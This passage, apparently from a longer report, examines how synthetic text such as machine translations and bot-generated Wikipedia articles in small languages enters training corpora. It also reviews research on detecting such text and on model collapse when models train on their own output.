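Detectors also tend to miss newer machine translation. Ozaman used two language models and the translation system NLLB-200 to translate Russian web pages into Kazakh. The mDeBERTa detector that caught 98.8% of text composed by familiar models flagged only 7.9% of these translations, and three other detectors flagged between 0.3% and 17%. A person wrote the Russian originals, so the translations keep human choices of content and structure, and none of the detectors had been trained to detect translation.

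So the 17.0% is mostly an estimate of what chatbots write and edit. It would leave out much of the machine translation in small languages. A low figure for chatbot text doesn't refute the first premise, which covers every kind of synthetic text.

### Human and machine translation in Swahili and Afrikaans

Finding machine translation requires a detector built for it. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested several such detectors on Swahili, Afrikaans, English and Spanish. For the two African languages, they took sentences that people had translated from English and had four open systems translate the same English sentences. Both versions have the same content, so a detector can't use the subject to tell them apart. The detector is given only the translation, which is usually all a corpus builder has.

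The sentences came from FLORES+, a standard test set for translation software, and SMOL, a Google collection with more conversational language. The team first asked three chatbots whether a person or a machine had translated each sentence. The table gives the percentage of human translations, then of machine translations, that each chatbot labelled correctly.

| Sentences | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
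|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 82 / 31 | 78 / 23 | 80 / 26 |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | 81 / 33 | 79 / 25 | 80 / 24 |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 77 / 27 | 73 / 25 | 75 / 14 |
| Swahili, SMOL | 83 / 37 | 77 / 46 | 80 / 38 |

Yemanberhan and colleagues conclude that the chatbots reliably recognise human translation but rarely catch machine translation. The first claim is too generous. A program that ignored the text and randomly answered "human" 80% of the time would correctly identify 80% of the human translations and 20% of the machine ones, and several of the chatbots' results are barely better. On the Swahili sentences from FLORES+, GPT-5 did worse than random guessing, labelling 25% of the human translations as machine-made but only 14% of the machine ones.

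Showing the chatbots six labelled examples didn't help much. On the Swahili sentences from SMOL, they caught about as many machine translations as they did without the examples, but wrongly flagged more human ones. All three chatbots date from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so a new test might give different results.

Trained classifiers did better. The team trained two multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 3,000 labelled FLORES+ sentences in each language. They also trained versions on *chunks*, passages of up to 300 tokens made by joining consecutive sentences, usually two to five. Each score below is the average of the percentage of human translations and the percentage of machine translations labelled correctly, so guessing would score 50.

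| Text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, chunks | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 67 | 97 | 64 | 87 |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | 67 | 94 | 75 | 80 |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 66 | 73 | 64 | 75 |
| Swahili, SMOL | 59 | 62 | 55 | 84 |

Longer passages helped in every row, probably because some signs of machine translation, such as the way sentences connect, don't show in a single sentence. This is encouraging for work on the web, where most documents are longer than one sentence. But the gain varied widely. On conversational Swahili, it was 29 points for XLM-R and only 3 for mDeBERTa.

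These scores are probably too high for real web pages, because they come from tests on translations by the same four systems used in training. When the team tried English and Spanish translations from three commercial chatbots not used in training, the share the classifiers caught fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. The team did not run that test for Swahili or Afrikaans, and the study did not include the free online translation services that many website owners use.

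Some detectors missed good machine translations more often than bad ones. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the translations into three quality groups using COMET, which works like CometQE but also uses a human reference translation. With all the languages pooled, the chatbots that had seen examples detected about 46% of the worst translations and 16% of the best, while mDeBERTa detected 88% and 55% when judging chunks. XLM-R detected about 82% of chunks in every quality group. Neither classifier had trouble with good translations when judging single sentences.

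A detector with mDeBERTa's pattern would miss more machine-translated pages as translation software improved. The share of pages it flagged could fall from year to year while the true share of machine translation rose. Regularly testing the detector on new translations would show whether its sensitivity had dropped.

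## Wikipedia editions filled by machine translation

Wikipedia is the clearest place to examine the second premise, that synthetic text enters training data in quantity, because developers routinely train models on it and its edit history is public. The history of each article lists the account behind every change and sometimes the software used. On most other websites, the only clue to who wrote a page is the page itself.

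### Why corpus builders trust it

Wikipedia has separate editions in more than 320 languages, each with its own volunteer editors. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff write in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) that Wikipedia is popular as training data because it is broad, well curated and under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text.

Google trained multilingual BERT, a 2018 language model, only on Wikipedia, using the 104 largest editions. It sampled the smaller editions more often than their size warranted so that English would not dominate the training data. According to the model's documentation, English text would otherwise have appeared 1,000 times as often as Icelandic, and the adjustment cut this to 100 times. Each Icelandic sentence, including any mistakes in it, therefore counted about ten times as much as an English one.

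Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of newer corpora, which cover the whole web. Bible and Wikipedia sites dominate most languages in FineWeb2, but mostly because of the Bible sites, as Penedo and colleagues note. Wikipedia's share is small in most of these languages. One reason must be that most of them have no Wikipedia edition. Penedo and colleagues do not give Wikipedia's average share in the languages that do have one, which would be more useful.

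Wikipedia also affects which other pages get into a corpus, because Penedo and colleagues based several of their filters on it. If an edition consists mainly of short machine translations, the features of those translations will become the filters' standard for normal text.

Later selection of documents may be no stricter. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open language model, explains that its developers kept only the top 10% or 33% of FineWeb2 documents by quality for 20 large languages. For all other languages, they picked documents at random, so a garbled Welsh article had the same chance of selection as a good one.

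### The Greenlandic edition

The best-known case is the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, a language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Jacob Judah (2025) describes it in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a report for *MIT Technology Review*. The edition opened in about 2003. Over nearly twenty years, hundreds of volunteers wrote some 1,500 articles for it, but almost none of them spoke Greenlandic.

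Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, became the administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia in about 2021. He found that people had been pasting in more and more machine-translated text. The articles had bad grammar and meaningless words, and one gave the population of Canada as 41. Some contained random strings of letters where the software had apparently failed to find a Greenlandic word. The people adding this text could not have noticed the errors. Wehr deleted almost all of the edition's content.

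More machine text arrived afterwards, and in September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which rules on opening and closing editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member's announcement of the decision, first cites the lack of a community. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had hardly grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, had often been nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator had to keep finding and deleting it, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. The remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, where volunteers develop editions that are not ready to open.

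The committee gave machine translation as one of several reasons, and was worried about harm to the language and its readers. It did not list AI training among its reasons.

The Greenlandic case is weaker evidence about training data than its fame suggests. The 1,500 articles contained some tens of thousands of words. Fifty thousand words would be 1% of a five-million-word corpus, and Greenlandic also has news and government pages online. The share could have been larger in a corpus that included Wikipedia more than once, but nobody appears to have traced a specific error from a Greenlandic article into a model.

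Deleting an article doesn't remove it from existing corpora, though. FineWeb2 includes old crawls, so it could contain Greenlandic articles that Wehr deleted years before Penedo and colleagues built it. It could also contain deleted articles from any other edition that volunteers have cleaned up since those crawls.

### Estimates from volunteers and a magazine

Judah also reported that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know the languages and read the articles, which gives them an advantage over any detector. But they didn't count articles in a random sample, and editors who spend their time repairing bad articles may overestimate how common such articles are.

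The magazine did its own audit of the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in Canada. It estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained portions made with translation software. The estimate includes pages that are only partly machine-translated, so the share of machine-translated words could be well below two-thirds.

### Forty-four Swahili articles

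*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) provides a more systematic count, although its main purpose was to compare how 20 Wikipedia editions describe the same 150 concepts, including karma, democracy and several chemical elements. Bots or translation might have made the editions look more alike than they are, so Chen checked the histories of 889 articles. These were every usable article in Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and a sample of 15 concepts in each of the other languages.

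Chen flagged an article if any of these conditions held:

- an editor created it with Content Translation, Wikipedia's own translation tool, which leaves a tag in the article's history;
- the account that created it has a name ending in "bot";
- accounts with such names make up more than half of the editors in its latest 30 changes.

In Swahili, 44 of the 106 articles (41.5%) met at least one condition. The rate was 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and at most 7% in most European languages.

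The Swahili figure is similar to the volunteers' 40% to 60%, but the two measure different things. Content Translation shows the original beside the new article and can supply a machine translation for the editor to revise. The tag shows how the article began, but a fluent speaker may have rewritten every sentence before or after publication. The third condition can also include articles that a person wrote from scratch. Most Wikipedia bots do maintenance such as repairing links, and they may be the only recent editors of a page that few people visit.

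However, the flag misses text that someone translated elsewhere and pasted in, which is what Wehr found in the Greenlandic edition. Chen acknowledges that it also misses translations made before the tool existed.

It is unknown how many of the 44 articles a speaker has since corrected. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, cites a finding that more than half of Wikipedia articles never improve in quality after their creation. The share is probably at least as high in an edition with few editors.

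The choice of concepts also affects the measured share. Reeves and Simperl report that bots generated more than half of all articles in the Vietnamese edition, yet Chen flagged only 13% of its articles on the chosen concepts. This is probably because bots write mostly about villages, beetles and other subjects found in large databases, while people write about subjects such as democracy. Chen's 41.5% for Swahili therefore can't be applied to the whole edition. If Swahili is like Vietnamese in this respect, the share across the edition is higher.

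### An early count with detectors

In 2024, Brooks and colleagues tried to estimate how much chatbot text was entering Wikipedia, using two programs that analyze the text itself. They ran Binoculars and a commercial detector, GPTZero, on 2,909 English articles created that August. They set each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people used language models to write. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 3.3%. Subtracting the expected false positives from the GPTZero figure gave an estimate of 4.4%.

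The researchers present this figure as a lower bound because they could not measure how much machine text the detectors missed. The rates were lower in German, French and Italian, possibly because the detectors missed more in those languages. The figure is also out of date, because new models and new rules have appeared in the two years since.

The study's sample included 57 articles that one prolific contributor to the Italian edition had translated from French. Binoculars flagged all 57 and GPTZero flagged none of them. Counts based on each detector alone would have given very different estimates of how much translated text was in the sample.

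### Cebuano and Scots

In 2002, a year after Wikipedia launched, a bot began turning United States census tables into short articles about American towns. The most extreme result of this method is the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines with some 20 million speakers. It has about six million articles, more than almost any other edition. Lsjbot, a bot built by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, generated most of them by filling in templates about species and places.

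Articles generated from templates are synthetic text, but their faults differ from those of a bad translation. A Cebuano speaker who corrects a template corrects every article made from it, so a million articles could have perfect grammar. Any mistake left in the template would appear in all of them. Even without mistakes, a model would learn little from the millionth article about a beetle that it had not learned from the first few hundred, because only the names and numbers change.

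Corpus builders are also likely to catch such articles when they remove near-duplicates. That step would not catch the Greenlandic translations, because each had different sentences. Multilingual BERT's list of 104 languages nonetheless included Cebuano, whose Wikipedia edition was among the largest mainly because of a bot.

Scots, a close relative of English spoken in Scotland, was also on the list. In August 2020, people discovered that one editor, an American teenager who did not speak Scots, had written at least 20,000 of the edition's articles, a third or more of the total. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of Scots, past or present. Much of the text was English with its spelling changed to suggest a Scottish accent. Speakers and other volunteers reviewed the edition and deleted most of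 the teenager's work. The edition had about 55,000 articles in 2018 and has about 34,000 now.

All 20,000 of those articles were human-written, so a perfect detector of machine text would have passed them. But a model trained on the edition in 2018 would have learned that people write Scots this way.

### Machines and missing speakers

The Scots case suggests that the errors lasted because too few people who knew the language were reading. The teenager filled the edition with bad Scots without software. The English edition supports this explanation, since it received plenty of machine text but had people to deal with it. Brooks and colleagues looked up the 45 new English articles that both of their detectors had flagged and found that most already carried a warning from a moderator or a bot, such as a notice that the article cited no sources. Moderators had deleted some of the worst, including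 one that praised a house then up for sale.

Automation still matters because it increases the number of articles to check. The teenager spent years on some 20,000 articles. Reeves and Simperl mention a single user who generated more than a million articles, of disputed quality, for the Egyptian Arabic edition. If a speaker could judge and repair one article every five minutes, a million would take about forty years of full-time work. The Greenlandic edition had few enough bad articles for one administrator to delete, but he could not also write an encyclopedia to replace them.

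An editor who fixes the grammar of a translated article usually leaves its order, emphasis and choice of facts alone, so some traces of the translation remain. Chen's study offers a partial test of whether translation makes articles in different editions more alike. It measures how much more two editions differ on a topic than on neutral subjects such as colours and numbers. If translation made articles more alike, removing the articles flagged as translations should have raised the average difference. For articles on religion, the average instead fell slightly, from 0.034 to 0.032. That is a little reassuring, but Swahili appears in only 19 of the 190 language pairs behind the average, and Chen compared only the opening section of each article.

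### The case for translated articles

Translation is a normal way to write Wikipedia articles, and readers can benefit a lot from it. Chen found that 44 of the 150 concepts had no Swahili article or only a stub. Without the flagged articles, the number of concepts with a usable article would fall from 106 to 62. People who read Swahili but not English would lose entries on basic subjects, and some of those entries may be good.

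A machine-translated article that is good enough for a reader may still be poor training data. A student looking up the boiling point of mercury can ignore an odd verb ending if the number is right, but a model trained on the Swahili text also learns the verb ending.

Two decades of articles by outsiders attracted one or two Greenlanders to the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which counts against another argument for translation, that it brings in editors. Supporters can argue that correcting a clumsy article is easier than starting from an empty page, and that speakers who come to fix a sentence may stay. In Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador, recruiting editors came first. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), the project spent 16 years in the Incubator, much of that time dormant, until a group revived it by recruiting and training contributors.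 It became an official edition in January 2026.

Two editions are too few to settle the matter, and Greenland may be a poor test because many Greenlanders can look things up in Danish. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an account of the island's language inequalities, describes how Danish and English dominate academic life for those who study in Denmark, and how public authorities often produce legal documents in Danish. People who have an encyclopedia in a second language have less reason to repair a bad one in their first, so speakers without that alternative might behave differently.

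### Rules on machine-written articles

The English edition has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its editors have been able to nominate suspected chatbot articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week of discussion. In March 2026, they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own writing or translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

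The translation exception is less risky in English than it would be elsewhere, because millions of people can read the result and recognise bad English. The rule applies only to the English edition, since each community sets its own policy on article text. If a small edition adopted the English rule unchanged, it would still admit machine translations of English articles, the kind of text that did the damage in Greenlandic. An edition with one active editor also has nobody to debate or enforce a policy.

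Before a new edition can leave the Incubator, its contributors must satisfy the Language Committee that the project is viable and that the language community wants it. This stricter test should keep out projects that no speakers support, but it does not help an edition that opened twenty years ago and has since lost its editors.

Since October 2026, the visual editor in every Wikipedia edition has by default warned people who paste in text that carries hidden markers from the major chatbots. The warning depends on those markers, so text pasted from an ordinary translation website would not normally trigger it.

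## What model collapse is and when it happens

The third and fourth premises of the argument are that synthetic text makes models worse, and that the harm builds up from one generation to the next. Most research on these questions is about *model collapse*, and its results seem to conflict. In some experiments, models trained on their own output decline into nonsense, while in others the decline stops if the original text stays in the training data. In one theoretical result, 1% synthetic data is enough to cause collapse. Much of the conflict arises because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things.

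### Three meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which they group loosely into three families.

- **Growing error on real data.** Researchers test each generation on human text that it has not seen. Depending on the paper, collapse means any rise in error compared with a model trained only on human text, a catastrophic rise, or a rise that never stops.
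- **A changed distribution.** The model's output no longer has the same mix as human text. It may lose its tail of rare words and topics, lose nearly all its variety, blur different kinds of text together, or contain things that the original data never would.
- **Less benefit from extra data.** Error normally falls in a predictable way as the training set grows, a relationship called a *scaling law*. Collapse here means that the error falls more slowly or stops falling.

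A model can collapse in one sense but not another. For example, it could lose thousands of rare words with little effect on its average error, because rare words make up a small part of any text.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image model on its own pictures of faces while keeping the original photographs. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, concluded that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. An error that rises and then levels off would support the third premise of the feedback-loop argument but not the fourth.

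*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes the field as still lacking a general definition of model collapse.

### Why variety shrinks

An example with numbers instead of text shows the basic mechanism. We start with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². We draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Each fit is one generation.

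The standard "maximum-likelihood" estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, x̄:

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (x_n − x̄)²] / n

This estimate is slightly too low on average. The squared distances from the *true* mean would average σ², but x̄ always sits in the middle of the sample, a little closer to the numbers than the true mean is. The gap is the expected squared difference between x̄ and the true mean, which is σ²/n. So the expected value of s² is σ² − σ²/n, or (1 − 1/n)σ². After t generations, the expected variance is

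(1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 99% is left.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that collapse still happens, because the variance in any one run eventually shrinks to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Suppose the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. An increase and a decrease together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance, so the variance shrinks in most runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. With n = 100, the median run has about 37% of its variance left after 100 generations with the correction, and about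 13% without it.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by the outcome of a single run. A developer trains only one sequence of models, so an average over thousands of hypothetical sequences gives little assurance about that one.

The mean also changes by a small random amount in each generation, and these changes add up, so the curve drifts away from where it started. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this growth, not the loss of variance, so the example contains two kinds of collapse with different causes.

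Both are slow when samples are large. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the number of generations before the spread nearly vanishes is roughly proportional to the sample size, n.

### Why rare words disappear

The same process works on words. Suppose a word has probability p, and a model writes n words, choosing each independently. The chance that the word never appears is

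(1 − p)^n

A word expected to appear once on average in a sample of n words (p = 1/n) has about a 37% chance of being missing from it. If the word is expected five times, the chance is 0.7%. A model that only counts words assigns a missing word a probability of zero, so the word cannot reappear in later generations.

Over several generations, a word that survives the first round may come through with fewer occurrences and disappear in the next. Suresh and colleagues worked out how fast this happens. For a rare word that occurs m times in the original corpus, the chance of surviving k generations is approximately

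1 − e^(−m × g_k)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − e^(−g) of the one before, so g₂ is about 0.63 and g₁₀ about 0.17. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

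Both results depend on the sample size, n. A larger n slows the loss of variance and gives each word more occurrences initially. The one-in-a-million word from the earlier example occurs five times in a small corpus, so it belongs in the second row of the table.

Suresh and colleagues checked their formula on simple models of English that predict each word from the few before it. Each generation produced a million tokens, and the formula closely matched the number of words that survived.

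Schaeffer and colleagues use a related calculation to argue that *total* collapse, in which the model can write only one word, is not a practical threat. The expected number of generations before it happens grows with the size of the dataset. With a dataset the size of all the world's public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. But rare words can disappear much sooner. A word that occurs once in a dataset of a quadrillion words has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

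Real language models build words from smaller pieces and learn patterns that many words share, so they can write a verb form that was not in their training data. This should slow the loss of rare forms. But Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error in real models besides sampling. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best version of it.

Developers also tend to generate text in ways that favour common words. One setting, the *temperature*, controls how closely the output follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. Another common setting, *top-p*, drops the least likely words at each step. These settings thin out or remove the tail, however large the sample is.

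### The first experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. In their language experiment, they further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's average perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34.

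To make the next training set, they divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more. The continuations formed a dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation. That model then generated the training set for the one after it, and so on. They ran each experiment five times.

In the main version, later generations were trained on none of the original articles, and performance fell. In a second version, every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

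The most famous example starts with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be causing the decline, so they penalised the model for repeating itself. The penalty made the output worse and doubled the perplexity.

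They describe two stages. In *early* collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the distribution. In *late* collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The experiment shows some of each, because later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned very high probability, but also some strange text that the first model would never have produced.

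In the experiment's 2023 results, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, perplexity on human text rose, fell back a little and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. That is a substantial loss of quality, but it doesn't show error growing without limit.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking words at random. This probably contributed to the narrowing, because beam search would favour common words even with an unlimited dataset. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of beam search from the effect of small samples.

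### Replacing and accumulating

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's synthetic text *replaced* all earlier data. On the web, new pages mostly add to the old ones. FineWeb2, for example, combines crawls from 2013 to 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore compared replacing with *accumulating*, in which each generation trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far.

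They used TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories totalling 470 million tokens. They trained small models of 9 to 126 million parameters from scratch, used each to generate a new set of stories as large as the original, and trained the next model on either the new set alone or the growing collection of original and generated stories. The table shows the *loss* on held-out stories. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 is a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 is about 18.

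| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the old stories with synthetic ones made every model worse, especially at low temperature, while adding synthetic stories to the old ones made none worse. The amount of data does not explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the small GPT-2 model's loss at generation 4 was 2.18, still well above its starting value.

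The slight improvement with accumulation may be due to extra training, since each generation had more text to train on. In an experiment with a fifth of the stories, the first model's loss was 2.56. Adding three rounds of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, but training on the original stories three times lowered it further, to 1.99.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were already synthetic. The stories use a young child's vocabulary and contain far fewer rare words than ordinary web text. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether rare words survive, although it is still a good test of whether average error grows.

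### The bound in a linear model

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that accumulation limits the error in a simple mathematical model. A *linear model* predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding up the results. It learns the weights from T examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces T new answers, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected error is

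E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, and after n generations the total is n × E₁. If the data accumulate, the total is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error stays below 1.645 times the first model's error no matter how many generations follow.

The two cases differ because the newest batch makes up a different share of the dataset in each. With replacement, the new batch is the whole dataset, so its noise fully affects the model. With accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the dataset, so it shifts the model's weights 1/n as much. The error depends on the square of that shift, so the nth batch adds error proportional to 1/n². Replacing the old data with a synthetic set that grows as large as the accumulated one falls in between, because the nth generation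 adds error proportional to 1/n.

| Set-up | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 × E₁ | 100 × E₁ |
| Replace with a growing synthetic set | 2.9 × E₁ | 5.2 × E₁ |
| Accumulate | 1.55 × E₁ | 1.63 × E₁ |

The error stays bounded even as the human share of the accumulated data shrinks towards zero. So a falling human share doesn't by itself mean that errors will keep growing, as long as the original text remains in the training set.

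The proof concerns average error and does not guarantee that variety survives. In another of the team's experiments, an image model was trained on accumulating pictures of faces. Its error rose slowly, and its new pictures still varied in major ways such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues describe how accumulation relates to the other meanings of collapse as an open question.

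The proof also assumes that the errors are random, so they partly cancel out as batches accumulate. If a translation system always mistranslates an idiom the same way, adding more batches will not cancel that error.

Developers rarely train on everything ever published. They filter the web and often sample what remains. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error appears to stabilise when the data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size, though nobody had proved that it must stabilise.

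### When more data stops helping

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study how synthetic text changes scaling laws. They start from a version of Zipf's law in which the probability of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^β, where β is greater than 1.

A model trained on T₀ words of human text will miss most words with a probability well below 1/T₀, for the reason given in the missing-word calculation. Its output therefore has its tail cut off at a certain rank. If a second model trains on T words written by the first, its error is roughly

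T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β

The first term shrinks as the second model gets more synthetic text. The second term depends only on how much human text the first model had, so the total cannot fall below it.

For example, let β be 1.5, which makes c one third, and ignore constant multipliers. If the first model trained on a million human words, the second model's error has a floor of 0.01, however much synthetic text it trains on. Increasing the synthetic text from a million to a billion words lowers the error from 0.02 to 0.011. A billion words of human text would give an error of 0.001. If n generations each train only on the previous generation's text, the floor rises to n × 0.01.

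Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions by training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on English Wikipedia text and then on its own output. They also trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The version trained on synthetic examples never learned some of the divisors that the version trained on clean data did.

Adding human data can remove the floor on error. When every question has one right answer, as in arithmetic, even a small share of human data lets the error fall again after a plateau, though a smaller share means a longer plateau. The effect is weaker for ordinary text, where a sentence can continue in many ways.

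### How small a share matters

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), reaches a bleaker conclusion: even 1% synthetic data in the training set can cause collapse, and mixing in human data does not generally prevent it. Collapse here has the third meaning, in which larger datasets stop improving the model.

Their proof uses a linear model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic data follow a slightly different rule from the real data. As the total amount of data grows with the mixture held constant, the extra error approaches

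(synthetic share)² × mismatch

where the mismatch measures how far apart the two rules are. This never reaches zero unless the synthetic share does, which is why any constant share counts as collapse. But the size of the effect varies enormously.

| Synthetic share | Extra error, as a share of the mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |

At a share of 1%, the floor is so low that other errors would probably hide it in most real models, but at 50% it could matter a great deal. The quality of the synthetic data also matters, because halving the mismatch halves the extra error. These figures come from a linear model and are only a rough guide to language models. The researchers also experimented with GPT-2 models, using simple stories written by another language model.

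The result does not contradict the bound for accumulating data, because an error can stay bounded without ever reaching zero, however much data is added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that random errors need not build up, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that a consistent difference between synthetic and real data does not average out.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the public alarm about collapse exaggerated. They expect that average error will neither shoot up nor grow without limit, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They do expect models to lose some of the tail, though they don't know how much or how quickly, and they think scaling laws may change. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, had worked on the accumulation study and were defending their own result. But their main criticism is sound, since most early predictions of disaster assumed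 that developers would throw away all human text after each generation.

Their forecast is about the largest models, whose developers have trillions of words, so it may not apply to small languages. The 1% result also applies less well to small languages, because it compares a mixture against an ample supply of real data, which developers working on these languages don't have.

### Which features fade and which grow

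The early studies measured collapse mainly through error and perplexity. Research from 2026 looks more closely at the language itself. For *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026), five English-language models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters each trained on their own output for ten rounds. In every round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, with no human text mixed in. Liu tracked 17 features of the writing. These are some of the changes for the smallest model, GPT-2:

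| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Regular past tenses | +80% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Dashes | +29% |
| Irregular past tenses | −52% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, so the text was becoming much more predictable. At the same time, some common measures of complexity went up, with more layers of grammatical structure in sentences and a wider range of words in each passage. Someone relying on those measures could have concluded that the writing was getting richer.

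Liu argues that features requiring more grammatical structure fade faster. Across the five models, this structural depth predicted the rate of decline better than frequency did (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23). Training on human text did not produce the pattern. If Liu is right, the missing-word calculation is only part of the explanation, because a feature can fade without being especially rare.

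The evidence for depth as the cause is weaker. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37, which could easily be chance with only 17 features. Exclamation marks need no grammatical structure, yet they almost vanished. The models may instead have drifted from conversational and informal writing towards essays. Question marks, exclamation marks and brackets are common in conversation and informal web pages, and connecting words are common in essays, so this shift would produce many of the same changes even if the models could still form questions.

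### Collapse as cultural evolution

The shift from irregular to regular past tenses resembles changes in human languages, such as English speakers replacing "holp" with "helped". Researchers study such changes through *iterated learning*, in which one person learns a small artificial language and then produces examples for the next person to learn from. Over a chain of learners, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn. If the learners don't have to communicate with it, the language can become too simple to express much.

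In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply this idea to language models. They ran ten generations with two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each generation produced 50,000 passages. They always trained the original base model on the latest passages, so any decline could pass between generations only through the text.

The study tested word forms in English, German and Turkish, and these became more regular in all three languages. The German and Turkish results are among the few on recursive training outside English, though neither German nor Turkish is a small language. The rest of the study covers only English.

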